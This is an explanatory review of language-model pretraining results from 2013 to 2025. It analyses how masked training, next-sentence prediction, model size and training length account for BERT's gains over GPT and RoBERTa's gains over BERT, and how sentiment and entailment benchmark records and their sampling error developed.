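Fine-tuning made ELMo worse on six of the seven tests, by up to 3.2 points. It made BERT-base better on six and left MultiNLI unchanged. Most of BERT-base's fine-tuned scores come from Devlin and colleagues, so the comparison isn't fully controlled on that side, but the contrast is too regular to be an accident of tuning. ELMo's LSTMs were also difficult to fine-tune. They needed discriminative learning rates, the slanted schedule and, in some cases, gradual unfreezing, which raised development-set F1 on finding names from 95.1 to 95.5, matching the score with frozen features.

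Fine-tuning thus did not work better for every pretrained network. It suited Transformers, but even they gained at most half a point on sentiment and MultiNLI. On those tests, it mainly reduced how much had to be added to the pretrained network. Frozen BERT-base reached 84.6% on MultiNLI with ESIM on top, and fine-tuned BERT-base reached the same score with a single new output layer.

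## Where did BERT's lead over GPT come from?

BERT came out four months after GPT. BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT, scored 86.7% on MultiNLI's matched test set, against GPT's 82.1%. BERT-base, which Devlin and colleagues built to match GPT's size, scored 84.6%. In their experiments, about half of BERT-large's lead on MultiNLI came from model size, and most of the rest came from a pretraining task that lets each word use the text on both sides of it. On SQuAD, the pretraining task mattered far more than size.

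### Why ordinary language models use only one side

OpenAI blocked attention to all later words in GPT so that the network couldn't copy the word it had to predict. Blocking attention only to the next word wouldn't be enough in a network with several layers. In "my dog is hairy", GPT predicts "hairy" from the vector it computes at "is". Even if "is" couldn't attend to "hairy", "dog" could take in information about "hairy" in the first layer, and "is" could get it from "dog" in the second.

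ELMo joins the outputs of its forward and backward models, but no layer inside either model combines left and right context.

BERT's main pretraining task, masked language modelling, removes the answer from the input instead of restricting attention. For each passage, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network has to predict the originals:

maximise Σ_{i ∈ M} log P(xᵢ | x̃)

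Here M is the set of chosen positions and x̃ is the altered passage. The program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a marker that means "hidden", swaps 10% for random tokens, and leaves 10% unchanged. In a 512-token passage, it chooses about 77 tokens, hides 61, swaps 8 and leaves 8 unchanged. If it chooses "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it usually hides the word, but occasionally replaces it with a random one such as "apple" or leaves it unchanged.

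BERT's pre-training used this mixture because the "hidden" marker never appears during fine-tuning. Since any token might be wrong or need predicting, the network has to compute a useful vector for every token. The choice of mixture made little difference after fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues tried six versions, and MultiNLI accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.4%. Always using the marker gave 84.3%, against 84.2% for the 80/10/10 rule. The rule helped more when they froze BERT and used its outputs to find names, scoring 94.9 F1 against 94.0 for the marker alone.

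BERT's second pretraining task is next-sentence prediction. Each training input has two spans of text. Half the time the second span really followed the first, and otherwise it comes from elsewhere in the training text. After "the man went to the store", the second span might be "he bought a gallon of milk" or a sentence about penguins. BERT predicts whether the second span followed the first, and is correct 97–98% of the time. Devlin and colleagues added this task because entailment and question answering both depend on how two texts relate, which language modelling doesn't teach directly.

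### The lead on MultiNLI, step by step

Devlin and colleagues deliberately kept many of BERT's design choices close to GPT's, but the models differed in more than their pretraining tasks. BERT's training text had 3.3 billion words (GPT's books plus English Wikipedia), compared with 800 million for GPT. Each of BERT's training steps used four times as many words as GPT's. BERT also learned its separator markers during pretraining, whereas GPT learned them only in fine-tuning, and BERT's fine-tuning used a learning rate chosen for each task.

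To separate these factors, Devlin et al. trained a left-to-right model the size of BERT-base, using BERT's data, input format and fine-tuning. They also trained a masked model without next-sentence prediction. The table gives development scores, which are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest.

| Model | MultiNLI | SQuAD | SST-2 | MRPC | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 82.1 | 77.8 | 92.1 | 77.5 | 84.3 |
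| Left-to-right, with a BiLSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 75.7 | 84.1 |
| Masked | 83.9 | 87.9 | 92.6 | 86.5 | 84.9 |
| Masked, with next-sentence prediction (BERT-base) | 84.4 | 88.5 | 92.7 | 86.7 | 88.4 |
| BERT-large | 86.6 | 90.9 | 93.7 | 87.8 | not reported |

BERT-large scores 4.5 points higher than the left-to-right model on MultiNLI. Masked training accounts for 1.8 of those points (40%), next-sentence prediction for 0.5 (11%) and larger model size for 2.2 (49%).

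The left-to-right model scored 82.1% on MultiNLI, the same score Radford and colleagues had published for GPT. Four times as much text, larger training steps and different fine-tuning therefore together made no visible difference. GPT's score is from the test set and the left-to-right model's is from the development set, but this matters little because BERT's scores were similar on both sets. BERT-base scored 84.4% on the development set and 84.6% on the test set, and BERT-large scored 86.6% and 86.7%.

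It is harder to rule out that several changes offset each other. To save time, BERT trained on passages of 128 tokens for the first 90% of its steps, while GPT always used 512. If the left-to-right model followed the same schedule as BERT, the shorter passages could have lowered its scores while the extra training text raised them.

Each share also depends on the order of the steps. Devlin and colleagues never trained a large left-to-right model, so the 2.2 points measure what model size adds to a masked model. Size might add more or less to a model like GPT.

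The 0.5-point gain from next-sentence prediction is not far above the noise, since the same paper reports BERT-base's MultiNLI accuracy as 84.4% in two experiments and 84.2% in another.

Wider and deeper versions of BERT scored higher. Widening the 12-layer network's vectors from 768 to 1,024 numbers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.7%, and then doubling the layers to 24 raised it to 86.6%. A BERT with only six layers scored 81.9%, almost the same as the 12-layer left-to-right model. On this test, BERT's two pretraining tasks raised accuracy about as much as doubling the depth from six layers to 12.

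### Why SQuAD depends so much on the right-hand side

Radford and colleagues did not test GPT on SQuAD, so the comparison there is with the left-to-right copy of BERT, which BERT beats by 13.1 points. Masked training accounts for 10.1 of those points (77%), next-sentence prediction for 0.6 (5%) and larger size for 2.4 (18%).

The gap is so large because of how BERT picks an answer. The input is the question followed by the paragraph, and BERT computes a final vector Tᵢ for each token. Fine-tuning adds only two new vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for the end. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

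P(start = i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

and the end works the same way. BERT then chooses the span from i to j, with j no earlier than i, that has the highest S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ.

If the answer is "movement of the monsoon trough", a left-to-right model's vector at "movement" reflects the question and the earlier part of the paragraph, but nothing after "movement". The model therefore has to rate "movement" as a possible start without information about what is moving, and "monsoon" as a possible end without the information that "trough" comes next.

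Classification doesn't have this problem, because GPT predicts the label from the last token, which can attend to the whole input. GPT still has a smaller handicap with sentence pairs, because words in the second sentence can attend to the first but not vice versa. BERT's attention runs both ways, which may be part of the reason masked training also helped on MultiNLI.

To make the comparison fairer, Devlin and colleagues added a BiLSTM with random starting weights on top of the left-to-right model. This supplied some right-hand context and raised the SQuAD score from 77.8 to 84.9. BERT-large leads this version by 6.0 points, of which 50% comes from masked training, 10% from next-sentence prediction and 40% from size. This is the better estimate for anyone choosing between the two kinds of pretraining, since nobody would use a left-to-right model on SQuAD without something like the BiLSTM.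 The BiLSTM left the MultiNLI score unchanged and lowered the other scores.

The researchers did not test the ELMo-style alternative of joining a left-to-right and a right-to-left Transformer. They argued that it would need twice as much computation and be poorly suited to question answering. When the question comes before the paragraph in the input, the right-to-left model processes the paragraph first, so its vectors for the paragraph can't depend on the question.

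### Sentiment and the smaller tests

On SST-2, the left-to-right model trails BERT-large by 1.6 points. Masked training accounts for 0.5 points of that gap (31%), next-sentence prediction for 0.1 (6%) and model size for 1.0 (63%). But on the test set BERT-large leads GPT by 3.6 points (94.9% against 91.3%), so this breakdown leaves more than half of the published lead unexplained.

The development set seems to be a poor guide here. When Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) fine-tuned both published models in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, GPT scored 93.2% on SST-2's development set and BERT-large 92.5%, the reverse of their order on the test set. The SST-2 shares are too uncertain to show more than that all three steps were small.

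Phang and colleagues' runs also allow a comparison of GPT with the left-to-right copy on development data alone. The copy scored 0.9 points higher on MultiNLI (82.1 against 81.2), but 1.1 lower on SST-2 and 2.6 lower on MRPC, the paraphrase test (77.5 against 80.1). The MultiNLI figures may not match exactly, because Phang and colleagues seem to have averaged the matched and mismatched sets. There is still no sign of a general benefit from the extra text.

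The MRPC result also suggests that the copy was weaker than GPT on some tasks. One likely reason is that GPT judges whether two sentences are similar by processing them in both orders and adding the results, a step BERT's input format doesn't include. So masked training's 9.0-point gain on MRPC probably overstates the benefit of using context on both sides of a word.

Next-sentence prediction made a large difference only on QNLI, a test that pairs questions with sentences. It added 3.5 points there, while masked training added 0.6.

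### RoBERTa's tests of data, training time and next-sentence prediction

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) at Facebook AI and the University of Washington repeated BERT's pretraining, varying one choice at a time. They found that BERT did no worse without next-sentence prediction. They kept BERT-base's design and reported the median of five fine-tuning runs. SQuAD scores are for version 1.1.

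| Pretraining | SQuAD | MultiNLI | SST-2 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of spans, with next-sentence prediction | 90.4 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
| Continuous text, without it | 90.4 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Continuous text from one document at a time, without it | 90.6 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 65.6 |

They suggested why Devlin and colleagues had found the opposite. The original test may have dropped the prediction task but kept its input format, in which half the inputs join two unrelated spans. Without the task, such inputs only shorten the stretch of connected text the model can learn from. If so, the masked model's 83.9% on MultiNLI was too low, and some of the gain credited to next-sentence prediction should be credited to masked training. The large effect on QNLI might have the same cause, but this comparison doesn't include QNLI.

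Liu and colleagues then took BERT-large's design and changed how they trained it. Each row of the next table adds to the row above.

| Training | MultiNLI | SQuAD | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, as published | 86.6 | 90.9 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa's training method, same kind of text (16 GB) | 89.0 | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| Ten times as much text (160 GB) | 89.3 | 94.0 | 95.6 |
| Three times as many steps | 90.0 | 94.4 | 96.1 |
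| Five times as many steps | 90.2 | 94.6 | 96.4 |

Ten times as much text added only 0.3 points on MultiNLI when the number of steps stayed the same. This fits the result for the left-to-right copy, where four times as much text showed no effect. Training five times as long on the larger collection added another 0.9 points.

The new training method gave the largest gain, 2.4 points, but it combines several changes. Liu and colleagues used about three times as many passages in total, all full length, as well as larger batches and a larger vocabulary. They also dropped next-sentence prediction and chose a new set of hidden words each time a passage came up. They did not test these changes separately in the larger model. In the smaller model, choosing new hidden words each time made almost no difference, so more training is the most likely cause.

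RoBERTa scored 3.6 points above BERT-large on MultiNLI with the same masked training task and almost the same network. That is twice the 1.8 points that Devlin and colleagues measured for masked training, and it supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that BERT was "significantly undertrained". Longer pretraining had already helped BERT-base, which gained almost a point on MultiNLI by going from 500,000 steps to a million.

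### Could GPT catch up with better fine-tuning?

Phang and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and the final task, in which they fine-tuned the model on a large labelled dataset. The intermediate tasks were MultiNLI, SNLI, QQP and an artificial one, which was to spot sentences from BooksCorpus where two to four pairs of words had swapped places. They used the development set to choose the best intermediate task for each GLUE task.

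With an extra training stage, GPT's average GLUE test score rose from 74.1 to 76.9, and BERT-large's rose from 80.4 to 81.8. This cut BERT's lead from 6.3 points to 4.9, or to 3.5 if only GPT gets the extra stage.

The extra stage helped most on RTE, the entailment set with only 2,500 training examples. It raised GPT's score from 56.0% to 69.1%, almost level with the 70.1% BERT reached without it, and raised BERT's score to 80.1%.

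Training GPT first on the swapped-words task, which uses single sentences, raised its development score on RTE from 58.1% to 66.1%, close to the 67.9% it reached after training first on MultiNLI. GPT's gain therefore did not depend on training with sentence pairs, and its poor published score on RTE partly reflected how badly it fine-tuned from so few examples. For BERT, the swapped-words task cut the RTE score from 70.0% to 59.6%.

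On MultiNLI, the largest dataset by far, none of the intermediate tasks helped GPT. It scored 81.2% without one and 80.7% to 81.1% with one, still about five points behind BERT-large. Better preparation for fine-tuning can explain part of BERT's lead on small datasets, but not on MultiNLI.

### Matched models in 2025

Liu and colleagues did not apply their improved training to a left-to-right model, so the advantage of masked training might have disappeared once both kinds of model were trained enough. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a much larger scale, training pairs of models on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair had the same design, text and training schedule, and differed only in the training task and the direction of attention. The table gives their MultiNLI accuracy.

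| Parameters | Left-to-right | Masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 77.6 | 79.5 | 1.9 |
| 32 million | 80.4 | 83.4 | 3.0 |
| 68 million | 83.9 | 87.0 | 3.1 |
| 150 million | 85.6 | 89.2 | 3.6 |
| 400 million | 88.2 | 91.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 billion | 89.9 | 91.8 | 1.9 |

The masked model scored higher at every size, by at least the 1.8 points in BERT's experiment. Going from 150 to 400 million parameters, close to the sizes of BERT-base and BERT-large, added 2.1 points to the masked model's score, almost the same as BERT's gain of 2.2.

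These pairs also include the large left-to-right model that was missing in 2018. The larger masked model scores 5.7 points higher than the smaller left-to-right model. Changing the training task first adds 3.6 points (63% of the gap), and increasing the size then adds 2.1. Increasing the size first adds 2.6 points, and changing the training task then adds 3.1 (54%). In either order, masked training accounts for more than half of the gap, a larger share than in BERT's own experiment.

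Training has improved enough since 2018 that a left-to-right model can now match BERT. In the same study, BERT-base scored 85.4%, and the left-to-right model with 150 million parameters scored 85.6%. The researchers chose the best of many fine-tuning settings for each model, so these scores are probably slightly high.

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of pretraining differently. Every model could attend in both directions during fine-tuning, however it had been pretrained, whereas Devlin and colleagues had kept the left-to-right restriction because lifting it lowered scores. The researchers trained models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds.

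Masked pretraining generally did better than left-to-right pretraining, with the widest gap on question answering, which included SQuAD. Letting left-to-right models attend to later words during fine-tuning therefore did not make up for the lack of this in pretraining. On finding names, however, left-to-right models matched masked ones and clearly beat them at 610 million parameters, perhaps because recognizing a name takes less context than finding an answer.

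Devlin and colleagues credited most of BERT's improvement over GPT to the two pretraining tasks and to using context on both sides of a word. Together, the two studies and the earlier tests support the claim about context well but not the claim about next-sentence prediction, one of the two tasks. The 2025 results suggest that Devlin and colleagues underestimated the effect of two-sided context on MultiNLI. Their account also fits BERT-base better than the headline scores, which came from BERT-large and depended a good deal on its size.

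The 2025 studies disagree about whether masked training should come first. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that left-to-right models were ahead on sentence classification and question answering for roughly the first quarter of the pretraining steps, whereas Devlin and colleagues had found the masked model ahead on MultiNLI almost from the start. The left-to-right models may have led early because they learn from every token, while masked models learn only from the tokens they have to predict. Using left-to-right training for the first quarter of the steps and masked training for the rest beat masked training alone with the same total number of steps.

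Weller and colleagues got a worse result when they gave finished left-to-right models another 50 billion tokens of masked training. MultiNLI accuracy rose only from 85.6% to 85.8% at 150 million parameters and fell from 88.2% to 87.6% at 400 million. They suggest that starting left-to-right helps only when models train on relatively little text. The amount of masked training may also matter. Their extra stage was only about 2.5% as long as the original pretraining, while the other study, where extra training did raise scores, used stages up to about half as long as the original pretraining.

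## How did sentiment accuracy move from 2013 to 2019?

Researchers published scores on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank throughout these years, so it shows the combined gain from changes that the controlled comparisons tested one at a time. On SST-2, the version with two classes, the best single model scored 85.4% in 2013 and 94.9% in October 2018, when BERT-large appeared. The record rose in five steps of 1.4 to 2.7 points. Two of those steps came in 2017 from language models trained on product reviews, and the better of these models also beat GPT, which came out half a year later.

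| Date | System | SST-2 | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Recursive tensor network | 85.4 | 45.7 |
| 2014 | Kim's convolutional network with word2vec | 88.1 | 48.0 |
| 2016 | Best networks before CoVe (NSE, NTI) | 89.7 | 53.1 |
| April 2017 | LSTM language model trained on reviews | 91.8 | 52.9 |
| August 2017 | CoVe | 90.3 | 53.7 |
| December 2017 | Sparse version of the review-trained LSTM | 93.2 | – |
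| Early 2018 | ELMo | – | 54.7 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 91.3 | – |
| October 2018 | BERT-base | 93.5 | – |
| October 2018 | BERT-large | 94.9 | – |

All scores are test scores. The 2016 row gives the highest earlier scores that McCann and colleagues list for ordinary task networks, and its two scores come from different networks. GPT and BERT have no SST-5 scores here because GLUE includes only SST-2.

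### Recursive networks and their successors

The first system in the series used no pretraining at all. The network that Socher and colleagues published with the treebank starts from random word vectors and a parse tree, which shows how words group into phrases. To get a vector p for "very good", it combines the vectors b and c of the two words:

p = tanh([b; c]ᵀ V [b; c] + W[b; c])

The W term is an ordinary weighted sum. The V term multiplies numbers from the two vectors together, so one word can change the effect of another. The network then combines "not" with "very good" in the same way, and continues up the tree to the whole sentence. It predicts a sentiment at every node in the tree, so every labelled phrase is a training example.

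The V term seems to have helped with negation. Socher and colleagues tested their network on 21 positive sentences and a negated version of each. It switched its prediction to negative in 71.4% of cases, compared with 19.0% for a naive Bayes classifier that used pairs of adjacent words.

"Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank" reported a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85.4%, but the new data probably accounts for more than half of that. The previous best system, a 2012 network by the same researchers, had scored just below 80% with the old Rotten Tomatoes labels. The same kind of network scored 82.9% on the treebank, which leaves about 2.5 points for the new design. Naive Bayes with word pairs scored 83.1%. The paper's often-quoted 80.7% for five classes is not comparable with later SST-5 scores, because it counts every phrase, and most short phrases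 are neutral. On whole sentences the figure is 45.7%.

Kim's convolutional network, which used pretrained word vectors but no parse trees, raised the SST-2 record to 88.1% in 2014. Over the next three years, researchers tried more elaborate designs, including LSTMs that follow the parse tree instead of word order. Three of the best single models that McCann and colleagues list scored 89.4%, 89.6% and 89.7%, a range of about five test sentences. SST-5 accuracy rose much more, from 48.0% to 53.1%, the largest rise in the five-class series, at a time when pretraining usually meant only word vectors.

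### The "sentiment neuron"

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, suspected that earlier sentence encoders did badly on reviews because they were too small and had trained on the wrong kind of text. Skip-thought, for example, had trained on novels. The researchers trained their own model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text.

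Their language model reads text one byte at a time, which for English mostly means one character at a time. After each byte, it updates its state and predicts the next byte. It has a single layer of 4,096 units and uses the multiplicative LSTM, a variant that learned faster than the standard LSTM in preliminary tests. The model was trained on one pass through the reviews, which took about a month on four graphics processors.

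To classify a sentence, Radford and colleagues ran it through the trained model and took the 4,096 numbers in the final state as frozen features. For the task itself, they trained only a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers. This classifier was far smaller than the task networks that CoVe and ELMo needed, yet it scored 91.8% on SST-2. The best earlier result they cite was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models. The classifier needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat every earlier system.

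So few labels were enough because one of the 4,096 units carried most of the information about sentiment, as the logistic regression's weights showed. On IMDb's long film reviews, this unit's value was clearly higher for positive reviews than for negative ones. A threshold on it classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit to a positive value, the model generated reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" A negative value led to complaints, though some still contained a sentence of praise.

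The model's pretraining used no sentiment labels. The sentiment unit probably formed because sentiment helps to predict text, since a review that starts with a complaint is likely to use more negative words later. Radford and colleagues left open why the model kept this information in one unit instead of spreading it over many.

### Did the reviews have to match the task?

How well the same frozen model did on other tests depended largely on how similar their text was to Amazon reviews. The table compares it with the best earlier result that Radford and colleagues list for each test. SICK relatedness involves rating how similar two captions are in meaning, and its scores are correlations multiplied by 100. The other scores are accuracy.

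| Test | Best earlier system | Review-trained LSTM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR (product reviews) | 86.3 | 91.4 | +5.1 |
| MR (film reviews) | 83.1 | 86.9 | +3.8 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 95.5 | 94.6 | −0.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrases in news) | 77.4 | 75.0 | −2.4 |
| MPQA (positive or negative opinion) | 93.3 | 88.5 | −4.8 |
| SICK relatedness (captions) | 86.8 | 79.2 | −7.6 |

The MPQA result is the most informative. MPQA also tests classification of opinions as positive or negative, but its sentences come from news articles, and the model's advantage disappeared on them. The CR result is probably too high, because CR's sentences come from Amazon and almost certainly overlap with the pretraining text. SST-2 is less affected because its sentences come from Rotten Tomatoes.

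The model had learned from product reviews, and even other kinds of reviews could be too different for it. On 598,000 reviews from Yelp, which covers restaurants and other businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and ended at 95.22%, below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only counts of short word sequences. Radford and colleagues thought the model had learned little about things like hospitality and location, which matter in Yelp reviews but not in product reviews. They also pointed out that a linear classifier on frozen features stops improving at some point, while a network trained on the task can keep using more data.

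"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" (2017) called it "unrealistic" to expect a model trained on a corpus of books, mainly romance and fantasy, to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. GPT tested almost exactly that a year later. It was pretrained on books and, after fine-tuning, scored 91.3% on SST-2, nine test sentences behind the LSTM trained on reviews. A larger model and fine-tuning could therefore largely make up for mismatched pretraining text. Matching text still helped, as Dai and Le had found with Amazon film reviews in 2015 and as ULMFiT's second stage showed again in 2018.

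### The sparse version

In a sparse network, most weights are exactly zero and the program skips them, so the network can have many more units for the same amount of computation. OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels* describes LSTMs with almost 20,000 units, about five times as many as a dense network with a similar number of parameters (roughly 100 million). The researchers repeated the sentiment experiment with both kinds, and the sparse network did better on every sentiment dataset. The GPT paper by Radford and colleagues lists the sparse network's SST-2 score as 93.2%, compared with 91.3% for GPT, and calls GPT's result "competitive".

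On IMDb, the sparse LSTM had an error rate of 5.01%, down from 7.12% for the original. ULMFiT made 8% fewer errors than the sparse LSTM and 22% fewer than the earlier system Howard and Ruder chose for comparison. ULMFiT's forward model alone did slightly worse than the sparse LSTM.

### Sampling error on 1,821 sentences

SST-2's test set has only 1,821 sentences, so each one is worth 0.055 points. If they are a random sample of sentences from film reviews, a system with true accuracy p has a standard error of

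√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.91 × 0.09 / 1,821) = 0.0067

or 0.67 points at 91%. A system that scores 91% could easily score anywhere from 89.7% to 92.3% on another sample of the same size.

All five steps in the record are larger than 0.67 points, but several gaps between neighbouring systems are smaller. CoVe beat the best network of 2016 by 0.6 points, the review-trained LSTM beat GPT by 0.5, and BERT-base beat the sparse LSTM by 0.3.

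A gain is the difference between two uncertain scores, so it is less certain than either. The next table gives the standard error of each difference, assuming the two systems' mistakes are unrelated.

| Step | Points gained | Test sentences | Standard error | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive tensor network to Kim | 2.7 | 49 | 1.1 | 18% |
| Kim to the best network of 2016 | 1.6 | 29 | 1.0 | 13% |
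| To the review-trained LSTM | 2.1 | 38 | 1.0 | 20% |
| To its sparse version | 1.4 | 25 | 0.9 | 17% |
| To BERT-large | 1.7 | 31 | 0.8 | 25% |

Every step is larger than one standard error, but only three are larger than two, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Assuming that the systems' errors are independent makes this test too strict, because all systems tend to fail on the same hard sentences. If half of BERT-large's mistakes were on sentences that the sparse LSTM also got wrong, the standard error of the last step would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. Calculating the actual overlap requires both systems' predictions, but the published scores give only totals. Record scores are also biased upward, since the highest of many scores is more likely than most to have benefited from luck.

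SST-5 has more test sentences (2,210), but accuracy near 50% is noisier, and the standard error at 53.7% is 1.1 points. ELMo's lead over CoVe is only one point. The evidence that CoVe set a record is weaker still. McCann and colleagues list 53.1% as the best earlier single model, but Radford and colleagues had put the state of the art at 53.6%, without naming the system. At 53.7%, CoVe classified only about two more test sentences correctly than a system at 53.6% would.

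### Phrase labels and ensembles

The models also trained on different amounts of labelled data. SST-2 has 6,920 labelled training sentences, or 76,961 examples with the treebank's phrase labels included. McCann and colleagues trained CoVe's task network on every phrase longer than three words, about 56,400 examples. GPT and BERT used GLUE's training set, which has about 67,000 examples, mostly phrases. The review-trained LSTM used only the sentences.

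The LSTM therefore beat CoVe with about an eighth as many labels, and its lead might have been larger with all of them. Having fewer labels may also help to explain why it scored 52.9% on SST-5, below CoVe. It learned the five classes from 8,544 labelled sentences, while CoVe's task network had 94,200 examples. Radford and colleagues found the weak SST-5 score confusing and gave no explanation.

Ensembles have a smaller effect. Combining 30 tree-structured LSTMs raised accuracy by 0.8 points, from 89.4% for a single model to 90.2%. If ensembles counted towards the record, the review-trained LSTM's gain over the previous best would be 1.6 points instead of 2.1.

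### The shape of the curve

Accuracy on SST-2 rose in fairly even steps. The largest came in 2017, when two versions of a review-trained language model, both using the same method, together raised the record by 3.5 points, from 89.7% to 93.2%, and cut errors by 34%. BERT-large then added 1.7 points and removed a quarter of the remaining errors.

Including the sparse LSTM cuts BERT's gain over the previous best score by more than half. Histories that go from CoVe (90.3%) to GPT (91.3%) to BERT (94.9%) leave it out, so BERT appears to jump 3.6 points after a long plateau.

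Most of the remaining gain came from model size. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, about as many as the sparse LSTM, and scored only 0.3 points higher. BERT-large has 340 million and scored another 1.4 points higher. BERT's main advance on this test was to match a specialized sentiment model with one that had trained on books and Wikipedia and could also do entailment and question answering.

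In 2019, RoBERTa reached 96.4% on the development set, compared with 93.7% for BERT-large. The gain of 2.7 points is about 24 of the 872 sentences, or 43% fewer errors. Development scores are a poor guide on this task, since BERT-large scored 1.2 points higher on the test set, so the true gain may well have been smaller. But if even two thirds of it is real, RoBERTa improved on BERT by as much as BERT improved on the sparse LSTM.

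## How did entailment accuracy move from 2015 to 2019?

SNLI and MultiNLI both test entailment between pairs of sentences, but BERT improved on GPT by much more on MultiNLI. SNLI accuracy rose from 77.6% in 2015 to 88.0% in September 2016, when word vectors were usually the only pretrained part of a network, and BERT later added just 0.9 points to GPT's score. On MultiNLI, BERT-large beat GPT by 4.6 points, the largest gain of 2018. Most of the difference arose because SNLI scores were already close to the limit set by the dataset's labels.

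### SNLI: most of the rise came before 2017

The table gives test accuracy for single models. The last column compares each score with the row above.

| Date | System | SNLI | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | LSTM | 77.6 | – |
| September 2015 | LSTMs with word-by-word attention | 83.5 | 5.9 |
| 2015 | mLSTM, a refinement of the same idea | 86.1 | 2.6 |
| June 2016 | Decomposable attention | 86.8 | 0.7 |
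| September 2016 | ESIM | 88.0 | 1.2 |
| August 2017 | McCann and colleagues' network with CoVe | 88.1 | 0.1 |
| Early 2018 | ESIM with ELMo | 88.7 | 0.6 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 89.9 | 1.2 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 90.8 | 0.9 |
| 2019 | SemBERT | 91.9 | 1.1 |

The corpus's web page, Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, lists most of these scores, but it includes ESIM only in combination with a second network, at 88.6%. ESIM's single-model score comes from Tay, Luu and Hui's *Compare, Compress and Propagate* (2018). Because Stanford's list omits that score, CoVe appears to beat the best earlier single model by 0.6 points. Its actual lead over ESIM was 0.1 points, or about ten of the 9,824 test pairs.

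BERT's score is also missing from the list. *StructBERT* (2019), which kept BERT's architecture and changed its pretraining tasks, reports 91.7% for its own model, 0.9 points above BERT. BERT, presumably BERT-large, therefore scored 90.8%.

In 2015, alongside their neural baselines, Bowman and colleagues trained a classifier on hand-designed features, such as every pair of words, one from each sentence, that share a part of speech. It scored 78.2%, slightly above their LSTM, and 50.4% without any features that identify particular words. Even with 100 training examples, it learned useful regularities of photo captions, for example that someone who is playing is probably outside.

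Their LSTM turned each sentence separately into 100 numbers, and a small network compared the two sets. *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2015) added attention, which let the network relate each word of one sentence to the words of the other. This network also used 100 numbers and was only slightly larger (250,000 weights against 220,000), but it scored 5.9 points higher.

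Two other pairs of networks give similar estimates. With 300 numbers per sentence, the mLSTM scored 86.1%, 5.5 points above an LSTM without attention. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, ESIM beat a BiLSTM without attention by 5.2 points on SNLI. None of these comparisons is controlled, but all suggest that attention between the sentences added five to six points. In McCann and colleagues' experiment, GloVe vectors, which the 2015 LSTM already used, added a similar 5.4 points. The pretrained models that followed, from CoVe to BERT, raised the score by 2.8 points over ESIM's.

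### Entailment without word order

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) showed in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* how well attention and word vectors could work alone. They argued that, to judge entailment, a system often needs only to match up parts of the two sentences. Suppose the first sentence says that Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning. "Bob is awake" follows because "awake" matches "cannot sleep", and "It is sunny outside" contradicts the first sentence because "sunny" conflicts with "thunder and lightning".

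Their network takes the fixed GloVe vectors aᵢ of one sentence and bⱼ of the other, after a learned projection to 200 numbers, and works in three steps. It first scores every pair of words and builds, for each word aᵢ, a weighted average βᵢ of the words in the other sentence:

eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ)

βᵢ = Σⱼ [exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)] bⱼ

It then compares each word with its match, and does the same in the other direction:

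vᵢ = G([aᵢ; βᵢ])

Finally, it adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence and predicts the label from the two sums. F, G and the final classifier are small networks.

None of these steps uses word order. The network still scored 86.3% with 382,000 weights, matching the best earlier network, which used LSTMs and had 3.4 million. Adding attention within each sentence, with a term for the distance between words, raised the score to 86.8%.

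The network ignores word order, and it wrongly labelled "A band watches the fans play" as following from "A band playing with fans watching". Two earlier networks that do use word order, one of them the mLSTM, made the same mistake. Bowman and colleagues had found the same weakness in all their models, which labelled "A man bit a dog" as following from a caption about a German shepherd biting a man. Such pairs were evidently too rare in SNLI to lower scores much.

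### Small steps, repeated runs and ensembles

After ESIM, each system's gain over the previous one on SNLI is small enough for other differences between experiments to matter. At 90% accuracy, a score on 9,824 pairs has a standard error of 0.3 points, and the difference between two systems has a standard error of about 0.4 if their mistakes are unrelated. CoVe's lead over ESIM is therefore indistinguishable from chance, and ELMo's is less certain than GPT's. Williams and colleagues got 86.7% from their own version of ESIM. That is 1.3 points below the usual figure, a larger gap than any later gain in the table.

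Combining several models raised accuracy about as much as a new kind of pretraining did. Stanford's list gives both a single-model score and an ensemble score for nine designs. The ensembles score 0.5 to 1.3 points higher, and their average gain of 0.9 points equals BERT's lead over GPT.

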